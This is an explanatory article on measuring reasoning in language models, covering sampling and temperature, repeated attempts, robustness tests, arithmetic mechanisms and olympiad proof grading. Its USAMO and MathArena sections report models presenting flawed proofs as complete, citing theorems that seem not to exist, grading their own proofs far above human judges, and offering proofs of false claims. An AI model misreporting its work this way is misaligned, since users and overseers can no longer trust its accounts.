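# Evaluating reasoning in language models: how problem complexity and sampling affect measured robustness

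## How a language model answers a problem and how the answer is scored

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents until it is good at predicting what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. These models now do arithmetic, write software and prove theorems. Researchers measure how well they reason by giving them problems with known answers and counting how many they answer correctly. A fixed collection of such problems is called a benchmark.

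A model that solves a calculation may fail on the next attempt, on the same problem with different numbers, or on a longer problem of the same kind. The conclusions we can draw from a correct answer depend on how the model produced it and how the researchers scored it.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Language models read and write in tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. For Claude, Anthropic's model, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Long numbers usually break into several tokens. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) argue that this adds to the computation these models need for arithmetic.

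To produce a token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software makes a weighted random draw. It appends the drawn token to the text, and the calculation starts again on the longer text. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

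Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $K$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the leading tokens. Suppose a model is partway through a multiplication and only three digits have any real chance of coming next, with made-up logits of 2, 1 and 0:

| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
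| "6" | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| "3" | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

If 8 is the right digit, then at temperature 1 the model writes a wrong digit here about a third of the time and continues from it. Whether this happens on a given run depends only on the random draw, because the model and the question stay the same.

As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so "temperature 0" means always choosing that token. Even so, the output often varies when the same request is repeated. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers sent one model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave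 Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When the engineers switched to routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

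Users cannot change the temperature on many current models. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and GPT-5 does not offer the setting, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes. Anyone testing these models therefore has to accept the variation in their answers.

### Thinking before answering, with and without tools

A model that must state a product immediately can do very little computation first. It does better if it writes out the working before it answers. For 348 × 276, it can write 348 × 200 = 69,600, 348 × 70 = 24,360 and 348 × 6 = 2,088, then add these to get 96,048. Each line becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) credits a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues with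 the technique of prompting models to write one. Developers have since trained some language models to write a long chain of thought before answering, and these are called reasoning models.

OpenAI tells its customers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of thinking tokens, depending on the problem, and lets them choose a level of "effort". Kreitner and colleagues measured how much reasoning plain calculations need. They gave eight leading models of the time, including GPT-5, nine kinds of numerical task with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The models did very well on addition with or without long reasoning. On multiplication and division, no model using little or no reasoning got more than 60% on a score that roughly measures the share of leading digits correct before the first error. Models did better only when they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for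 a single calculation.

Reasoning effort still affects scores for newer models and easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Its strictest measure requires 16 correct answers out of 16, four on each of four closely related questions. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on this measure without thinking tokens and 44.7% at high effort.

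Long reasoning can affect a model's measured accuracy in two ways. First, small numerical differences early in a response have more text in which to change the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, a rounding difference in the first few tokens can lead to a different chain of thought and change accuracy, even when the software always picks the most likely token. Second, a response can reach the token limit, the maximum amount of text that the tester or provider allows per response. A model can use all of its tokens on reasoning and stop before writing an answer, so OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to start with. Graders normally count an empty answer as wrong.

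How much the token limit matters varies a lot between experiments. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, responses that hit the limit made up only 2% of failures. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight reasoning models add and multiply numbers of one to ten digits, in decimal and in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. They capped each response at 10,240 tokens. Responses to the base-7 multiplications averaged 7,391 tokens, and in the most demanding conditions the average reached the cap, so practically every response must have run out of space. Failures in those conditions may be due to the cap as much as to the difficulty of the arithmetic.

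Some evaluations also give the model tools. With a code interpreter, the model writes a short program, a separate system runs it, and the result comes back as more text. The product 348 × 276 then takes one line of code, and the interpreter computes it correctly. Kreitner and colleagues point out that errors remain possible, because the model still has to identify the operations the problem needs and set each of them up correctly. Success with tools is evidence that the model can set up a calculation, but testing whether it can carry one out requires removing the tools. Outsiders can't always tell whether a model used tools. Kreitner and colleagues told the commercial models not to use calculators and saw nothing suspicious in their reasoning, but could not rule out hidden tool use, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds.

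### Items, attempts and success probability

An *item* is one problem put to a model, with a known way of grading the answer. An *attempt* is one sampled response to an item; papers also say sample, rollout or trial. The *success probability* is the chance that a model answers a given item correctly in one attempt under stated conditions. In symbols close to those of Liu and colleagues,

$$p(x) = P\big(y = a^\star(x)\big)$$

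where $x$ is the item, $a^\star(x)$ its correct answer and $y$ the final answer in one attempt. The "stated conditions" include the wording of the prompt, the temperature, the effort level, the token limit and the tools. Change one of them and $p(x)$ may change too.

Researchers estimate a model's success probability on an item as $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of attempts and $c$ is the number of correct ones. Kelly and colleagues made six attempts per item, and Liu and colleagues made 32 in their arithmetic tests. A model with a success probability of 0.9 gets all six attempts right about 53% of the time, so a perfect record on one item can't distinguish it from a model that never fails on that item.

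Grading also introduces some error. Arithmetic is simple to grade, since a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. If a model is asked for 5 + 6 in base 7, it must write 14, and the decimal answer 11 counts as wrong. For free-form answers, Kelly and colleagues used another language model as the judge. They had a second model audit the answers marked wrong, and it flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct.

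A benchmark score is the average of the success probabilities over all $N$ items, or rather an estimate of that average:

$$S = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N}{N}$$

Papers usually call the average success probability across a benchmark's items pass@1. Very different sets of probabilities can have the same average. For example, on a benchmark of 100 items, model A might have a success probability of 0.8 on every item, while model B always solves the same 80 items and never solves the other 20. Both have a pass@1 of 80%, but if the benchmark is run twice, A will solve about 64 of the items both times, while B will solve the same 80. Users of B can learn which problems to avoid giving it. With A, they can't trust any single answer, but they can benefit from trying again if they have some way to check the result.

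One run of the benchmark can't tell A from B, and a little algebra shows why. The variance of the right-or-wrong outcomes splits into two parts:

$$S(1-S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - S)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}p_i(1-p_i)$$

The first sum measures how much items differ, and the second measures how much attempts at the same item differ. The split is 0 + 0.16 for A and 0.16 + 0 for B. The left side depends only on the score, so a single run gives no information about the split, and estimating it requires repeated attempts at the same items.

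Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times with each of two prompts on 99 programming problems. For the median model, the variation between attempts was about a third as large as the variation between problems; across models the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.71. These real models fell between A and B, mostly nearer to B. Zhou tested only one benchmark at one temperature, and the balance can differ elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall on their strictest measure to questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half to questions it got right only some of the time. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) is a test suite built around repeated runs because a single average does not distinguish a system that is reliably right from one that is right only on average.

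One of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, multiplied six-digit numbers in base 7 correctly on the first attempt for 7 of 50 items (14%). After 32 attempts per item, it had solved 42. If every item had a success probability of 0.14, the chance of failing all 32 attempts would be $0.86^{32}$, or about 0.8%, so we would expect at most about one unsolved item, but eight remained. The calculation is rough because the 14% is based on only seven successes, but it suggests that the average combined items the model solved fairly often with items it hardly ever solved.

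### Three ways of testing a success

Suppose a model without tools correctly gives 96,048 as the product of 348 and 276. We can test that success in three simple ways.

One way to check whether a correct answer was lucky is to give the model the identical item several more times, which shows whether its probability of success is near 1. *When Elo Lies (2026)* reports three runs of several models on the same eight programming contests from the website Codeforces, scored on a rating scale like the one used in chess. MiniMax-M2 scored 1832, 1503 and 1483 because it solved different problems each time, while Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948. A model's overall score can also stay steady while its answers to individual items vary. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5's overall success rate stayed close to 96% over three runs, but the number of valid answers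 changed from run to run for 10 of the 43 requirements in the test.

Another is to change the numbers or the wording, for example to 352 × 267 or to a stadium with 348 rows of 276 seats. An item rewritten in this way, so that the same method still solves it, is a *variant*. A model that multiplied to get its answer should do about as well on the variant, but one that had seen the original product in its training text may not. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* cites work from 2023 in which small changes to the numbers turned right answers into wrong ones even without random sampling, so chance can't explain the errors. Current models show something similar on other kinds of question. In one group of four related spatial puzzles from Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Models failed 78 of 108 attempts at that variant and 11 of 324 attempts at the other three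 puzzles combined.

Another way to make a problem harder is to use longer numbers. Long multiplication of 34,812 × 27,659 takes 25 single-digit products and more carrying, while 348 × 276 takes nine. Counting steps is only one way to measure difficulty. Performance can drop abruptly as numbers get longer. In base-7 multiplication, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed to solve 6% of the three-digit items and 74% of the four-digit items within 32 attempts. But in decimal addition, all eight models solved every item within 32 attempts, even with ten-digit numbers.

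*Robustness* means passing all three tests, and a model can fail any one of them while passing the others. For example, a model that randomly drops a carry in one attempt out of five, regardless of the numbers or their length, would still score 80% on new or longer numbers. Only asking it the same problem again would reveal the fault. The smallest DeepSeek model came close to an extreme version of this when adding three-digit numbers in base 7. It solved 8% of the items on the first attempt but 98% at least once in 32 attempts.

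A model can also fail on one variant of a question and answer the others correctly. Among the 12 best models in Humanity's First Exam, most of the four-question groups with any failure had failures on only one question, and the model answered each of the other three correctly six times out of six. Someone who tested only those three could have repeated them many times without finding a failure. Failures can also depend on a problem's length. A model might multiply any pair of three-digit numbers correctly every time, yet fail on every pair of forty-digit numbers because the working exceeds the token limit. Raising the limit might be enough to fix this.

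## What one correct answer shows about general ability

A model that correctly gives 96,048 as the product of 348 and 276 may still be unable to multiply three-digit numbers in general. Even a model that can multiply them will sometimes get a product wrong.

### Capability and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does on a particular occasion). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, credits the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and argues that researchers should apply it to machines. His examples come from developmental psychology. Babies drop their toys as though they didn't know that things fall, but in experiments they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that babies do know about gravity, and that poor motor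 control may explain the dropped toys.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to add when addition is the best explanation of its output. Their test is that the answer should change when the question changes from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, but not when it is only reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so its correct answer isn't evidence that it can add.

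In the full definition, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many items whenever it tries. The prompt and the sampling method count as background conditions, so an item's success probability can change with the prompt while the capability stays the same. Harding and Sharadin set no general threshold for "reliably" because it depends on the task. For a harmful task, such as writing hate speech, a single success may be enough to cause concern.

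### Routes to a correct answer

A model can arrive at a correct answer in at least four ways. It may follow a general procedure, such as long multiplication, which works for any pair of numbers apart from occasional slips. It may instead follow a procedure that works only in a narrow range, such as adding column by column without carrying, which gives the right answer for 23 + 34 but the wrong one for 27 + 38. Two random digits add up to 9 or less 55% of the time, so this procedure gets 55% of two-digit sums right, 30% of three-digit sums and 17% of four-digit sums.

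The model may also recall the answer from its training text, which can contain the test questions, or it may guess. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores the question and picks every token at random. With enough attempts, it would produce any answer that a language model can produce, but nobody would say it can do arithmetic.

Narrow procedures can be hard to spot because they may score well on a whole benchmark. Harding and Sharadin cite work from 2019 on BERT, an early language model, which did well at judging whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Simple rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, explained much of its success. When the 2019 researchers wrote items on which these rules give the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped. Models that write out their working can also reach a right answer through faulty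 steps.

### How much evidence one success provides

A correct answer favours one of these explanations over another to the extent that it was more likely under the first. Suppose a general procedure is right 98% of the time and a narrow one is right on 20% of fresh items, which is about what addition without carrying would score on four-digit sums. The likelihood ratio for one success is

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{general})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{narrow})} = \frac{0.98}{0.20} = 4.9$$

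We multiply the starting odds by this ratio. Someone who began with even odds should now think the general procedure 83% likely, and someone who began at 100 to 1 against it should move to about 20 to 1 against. Ten independent successes multiply the odds by $4.9^{10}$, or about 8 million, which would move the person who began at 100 to 1 against to about 80,000 to 1 in favour.

A failure is stronger evidence than a success here, because the general procedure rarely fails. One failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.80, or 40 to 1 in favour of the narrow procedure. Nine successes and one failure still favour the general procedure by about 41,000 to 1, compared with about 8 million to 1 for ten successes.

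All of this depends on the items being fresh and independent. If the tester chooses ten sums that need no carrying, a model that never carries will get all ten right. The ratio is then $0.98^{10}/1$, or 0.82, which very slightly favours the narrow procedure. The same problem arises when the answers are in the training text, because a model can recall them. The tester also has to count every attempt, since reporting only the successes changes the ratio.

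The form of the answer also matters. A guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so a correct answer is only 1.96 times as likely under the general procedure as under guessing. If the answer is a 20-digit product, a guesser could estimate the first three digits and work out the last two from the last two digits of the numbers being multiplied. That leaves 15 digits, and the chance of guessing them all is one in $10^{15}$. A model would have to answer about 50 yes-or-no questions in a row correctly to give equally strong evidence against guessing.

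Long items are also more likely to be new to the model. There are only 8,100 multiplications of two two-digit numbers, and the test set in *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, includes all of them. A perfect score on those would rule out undiscovered failures in that range, but a model could achieve it by memorising the answers. There are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ multiplications of two ten-digit numbers, far too many to memorise. A model can still have seen particular long answers. Many web pages show that 1,111,111,111 multiplied by itself is 1,234,567,900,987,654,321, so a model that gets this right may be recalling it.

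### GPT-3's sums in 2020

An early test of these explanations appears in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3. The researchers generated 2,000 random items for each of ten arithmetic tasks and accepted only exact answers. GPT-3 had to answer immediately, without written working. They compared prompts containing only the question with prompts that also contained solved examples. *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists the scores for both, in percent:

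| Digits | Addition, question only | Addition, with examples | Subtraction, question only | Subtraction, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9 | 100.0 | 58.0 | 98.9 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 80.2 | 48.3 | 94.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 25.5 | 7.5 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 9.9 |

(The survey has 80.4 for three-digit addition with examples. The table uses OpenAI's own figure.) On two-digit multiplication GPT-3 scored 29.2% with examples.

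OpenAI's researchers then checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums. They searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions, written with either plus and equals signs or the word "plus", and found 17. For subtraction they found two. GPT-3 had answered about 1,600 of the additions correctly, so recall of those exact sums could explain only about 1% of its successes. The researchers also noticed that many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation.

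The search makes simple recall unlikely for most of these items, but it would have missed sums written in other ways, such as in a table. It also can't detect subtler kinds of dependence on the training text. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, cites research in which models' accuracy at arithmetic was highly correlated with how often the numbers appeared in text. GPT-3 did recall some sums. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly added 12,345,678 and 87,654,321 to get 99,999,999, but gave the same answer after the researchers removed the last digit of the second number. The correct answer to the changed problem is 21,111,110.

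The missed carries are ambiguous, because a narrow procedure would also produce them. The drop in accuracy with length is better evidence. If GPT-3 had used one general procedure with a fixed chance of a slip in each column, its 80.2% accuracy on three-digit sums would imply about 69% on five-digit sums. It scored 9.3%, even though about 19% of the "five-digit" sums contained at least one shorter number, because the researchers drew the numbers at random from 0 to 99,999. But 9.3% is still thousands of times better than guessing. GPT-3 seems to have had a way of adding that worked well for small numbers and broke down as they grew.

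### Longer arithmetic since then

Current models can handle much longer numbers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the leading models got more than half of the multiplications right for numbers of up to eight digits, while the accuracy of smaller models fell sharply at four digits. All the models failed at 15 digits. Long additions were much easier, as expected, because the school method for adding two 15-digit numbers has 15 columns, while multiplying them takes 225 single-digit products.

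Kreitner and colleagues, whose tests showed how much multiplication depends on long reasoning, also counted how often the first 15 significant digits of an answer were all correct. Some of their results for numbers of up to 15 digits, in percent:

| Model | Reasoning | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 76.6 | 14.2 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 | maximal | 98.4 | 97.8 | 91.4 |
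| DeepSeek v3.1 | none | 74.6 | 20.2 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | maximal | 92.4 | 63.6 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 82.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | maximal | 91.0 | 42.2 | 48.0 |

These models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. GPT-5 with maximal reasoning got almost every multiplication right. This does not flatly contradict the failures in *Beyond Accuracy*, because the two studies tested different items and this score checks only the first 15 digits of a product that has 29 or 30. But by Harding and Sharadin's definition, the table is good evidence that GPT-5 can multiply long numbers, assuming it did not use a calculator. Someone who tested it only with minimal reasoning would have reached the opposite conclusion.

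There is also some evidence about how these models reach their answers. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* reports that a simple measure of workload, the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, strongly predicts accuracy. By this measure, 348 × 276 has a load of 36 and 300 × 200 has a load of 12, even though the numbers are the same length. If accuracy falls as the load increases, the model is probably calculating the answer rather than recalling it. The evidence is not conclusive, because round numbers are also more common in text, so a model is more likely to have seen their products.

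### How models add internally

Researchers can also look inside a model for the procedure it uses. In activation patching, a common method, they run the model on one sum, record part of its internal activity, insert that part into a run on a different sum, and see how the answer changes. This shows which parts of the model affect the result.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models do arithmetic, including GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. In Llama3-8B, about 1.5% of the neurons (the small units of computation inside each layer) in the middle and late layers were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an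 even first number. Each adds a little to the score of the right answer, 158, and together they make its score the highest.

The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On items to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of only 29% from an initial 95%, because other rules still supported the right answer. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that these models neither memorise sums nor follow a robust algorithm. When Llama3-8B made a mistake, it was usually because the rules that applied gave too little support to the correct answer, rather than because there were too few rules.

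Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly method when they studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. On a circle with period $T$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $360° \times a/T$. To add two numbers, the model in effect adds their angles.

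For 36 + 59, the angles on the dial with period 10 are 216° (the position for 6) and 324° (the position for 9). They add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, so the last digit is 5. On the dial with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position for 95. Neighbouring numbers on this dial are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Positions on the period-10 dial are 36° apart, so the last digit is much harder to misread.

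This method would work for any pair of numbers in the range if the model carried it out exactly, but GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. All three did worse on larger numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed where in GPT-J the dials for the sum appear, but could not show how the model combines the two sets of angles.

Two of the models appear in both studies, so the two accounts should be compatible. Nikankin and colleagues treat dial-like features as part of a larger mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the method they describe may be one of several that a model uses at once. The difference may be partly in how the studies describe the same behavior. For example, a neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 can be described both as a rule of thumb and as a readout of a dial-like feature.

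Either way, the mechanisms lie between a fully general procedure and a very narrow one. They cover many sums that the model never saw in training, but both teams tested only numbers that fit into a single token, and GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones. The evidence for longer numbers is mixed. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that models handled each digit position of a sum along a separate internal pathway, even when several digits shared a token, which is closer to the school method. But *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that a small model, Gemma-2-2b, changed its method with the number of digits when adding numbers of up to nine digits, rather than learning one general rule.

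All of these are fairly small models, released between 2021 and 2024, and they answered without written working. A reasoning model can write out long multiplication step by step, so it only needs to do small sums internally. A rough method that works for small numbers may be enough for those sums, and the written steps may extend it to larger numbers. This would fit GPT-5's jump from 14.2% to 97.8%, although none of these studies examined GPT-5's internals.

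### Can failures show that an ability is missing?

In July 2020 Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, reminded users of GPT-3 that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 failed, Gwern could nearly always find a prompt and settings that worked, and concluded that "the failure was mine". Spelled out, the argument for presence runs:

1. The model gave a correct answer.
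2. A model without the relevant knowledge would almost certainly not have given it.
3. So the model has the knowledge.

And the argument against proving absence:

1. A model may fail because of the prompt, the settings or an unlucky draw, even if it has the knowledge.
2. If some prompt and settings would make it succeed reliably, it has the knowledge.
3. Nobody can try every prompt and setting.
4. So no number of failures proves that the knowledge is absent.

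The argument for presence is weakest in its second premise, that a model can't answer correctly without the relevant knowledge. This is true of a 20-digit product the model hasn't seen before, but not of a yes-or-no question, which a model that knows nothing gets right half the time. Nor is it true of GPT-3's answer of 99,999,999, unless "knowledge" means only having stored that one answer. The premise is weaker still when someone has searched a long time for a working prompt, because that person may have supplied some of the knowledge. The blogger nost (2021) points out in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft that nost no longer fully endorsed when publishing it, that such a search tests a human and a machine together. But nost accepts that if one prompt works for every variation of a task, the model must really know how to do it.

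The first premise about failures has held up well. GPT-3's score on two-digit addition rose from 76.9% to 100% when the prompt included solved examples. Kantamneni and Tegmark got significantly better results from their models by adding instructions to a bare sum. nost offers an explanation for models like GPT-3, which learned only to continue text. People make mistakes when they write, so a model that predicts text well will sometimes predict a mistake even when it could have produced the right answer.

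Repeated failures can be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, though they can't strictly prove it. Suppose any one prompt has a 30% chance of completely hiding a capability the model has. If the model fails 20 times with the same prompt, the odds that it lacks the capability rise by a factor of only about 3.3, because a bad prompt would explain all 20 failures. Another 2,000 failures with that prompt would add almost nothing. But if the model fails repeatedly with each of five independently designed prompts, the odds rise by a factor of about 410, because the chance that all five would hide an existing capability is $0.3^5$, or 0.24%.

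Prompts meant to show that a model lacks an ability must not share a defect. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning would probably have scored poorly on all five rewordings of a multiplication problem. The tester has to think of the likely obstacles and remove them. Firestone gives an example with chimpanzees, which don't learn to speak when raised among English speakers, perhaps because of their vocal tracts. To remove that obstacle, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and Firestone considers it safer after this to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

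For language models, nost recommends fine-tuning, which is further training on solved examples of the task, because it removes any doubt about what the tester wants. Fine-tuning can give very different results from prompting. On most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, a fine-tuned version of BERT, 500 times smaller, did about as well as GPT-3 did with examples in its prompt. Success after fine-tuning may not show that the ability was there before, since the training might have taught the model something new. But if a model still can't do the task after well-run training on many solved examples, a misunderstood prompt is no longer a plausible explanation for the failure.

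## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong. Answer grading, which checks only the final answer, would give the first calculation full marks. Most mathematics benchmarks rely on it because it takes little work. Solution grading also checks the steps and would reject both calculations. It takes much more work because, until recently, an expert had to read every solution.

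### Olympiad proofs

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a high-school contest with six proof-based problems, each worth seven points. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to eleven reasoning models, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted each problem four times. Four judges with olympiad experience wrote a marking scheme for every problem, and two of them marked each solution independently.

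Problem 5 shows how far apart an answer and a solution can be. It asks for which positive integers $k$ the expression

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^{k}$$

is a whole number for every positive integer $n$. For $n = 2$ it equals $(2 + 2^k)/3$, which gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for $k$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Someone who stops there and guesses "the even numbers" has the right answer. The hard part is proving that every even $k$ works for every $n$, and no model averaged more than 0.3 of the seven points on this problem. Petrov and colleagues noticed that models often did what our guesser did: they saw a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always holds. The model QwQ had the opposite trouble. It worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then gave just 2 as its final answer. The researchers blame training that rewards a single final answer.

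The same research group also ran these models on contests that ask only for answers, as Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, report. Two of those contests are the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT):

| Model | AIME 2025, answers | HMMT 2025, answers | USAMO 2025, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 82.5% | 10.3 of 42 (25%) |
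| o3 | 89.2% | 77.5% | 9.1 of 42 (22%) |
| o4-mini | 91.7% | 82.5% | 8.0 of 42 (19%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 41.7% | 2.0 of 42 (5%) |
| QwQ | 65.8% | 47.5% | 1.2 of 42 (3%) |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 67.5% | 0.9 of 42 (2%) |

The highest USAMO score was 12.6, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 that came out two months after the contest.

USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so the grading can't explain the whole gap, but difficulty can't easily explain all of it either. Students qualify for the USAMO partly through the AIME, and their median USAMO score was 15 of 42. On the AIME, o3-mini scored above 84.4%, the threshold for the top 1% of human contestants, but it earned less than one point for its USAMO proofs.

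The most common faults were logical, such as an unjustified step or a crucial claim dismissed as trivial. Students usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their solutions as complete. The notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at problem 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro also cited theorems that don't seem to exist. Using models as graders didn't help much. Given the marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini awarded its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human judges.

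Models have become a lot better at writing proofs since then. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, the best models that Balunovic and colleagues tested scored just under 40%. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 of 42 points at the same contest. A year later, the Chinese company RedNote had a perfect score. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that Huawei also announced a perfect score, that RedNote had submitted its model's solutions to the organisers for grading, and that seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

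Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the MathArena team has now retired its contest benchmarks in favour of problems from new research papers. An earlier abstract of the paper reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, which left little to measure. One of the new tests asks for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. A proof that passes can't contain a faulty step, although someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Lean therefore makes grading solutions about as easy as grading answers, for any problem that can be stated in Lean.

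Another of the tests asks models to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grader only has to check whether the model claimed one. Across the team's current tests, the top score rose from just under 20% for GPT-5 to 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol in about a year. On the August 2026 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, and it labelled all its wrong final answers as guesses. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 54% and sometimes offered proofs of false claims.

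### Right grids, wrong rules

Most USAMO problems have no answer apart from the proof, so they can't be used to measure how often a right answer comes from bad reasoning. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple ideas such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid.

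The researchers asked three models for the new grid and for the rule in words. They sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fit all the examples, and incorrect rules. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. The models received the grids as numbers, with an arbitrary digit for each colour, and Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the digits that occur least often and return the second smallest. This rule produced the right grid, but it could produce a wrong one if the colours had different digits.

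These are the results when the models could also run Python code:

| Model | Correct grids, from numbers | Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule | Correct grids, from images | Intended rules, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw images, got 73% of the grids right, and about 7% of those came with an unintended or incorrect rule. So o3 got the grid right with a rule other than the intended one on about 20% of all the puzzles, and people did on about 5%.

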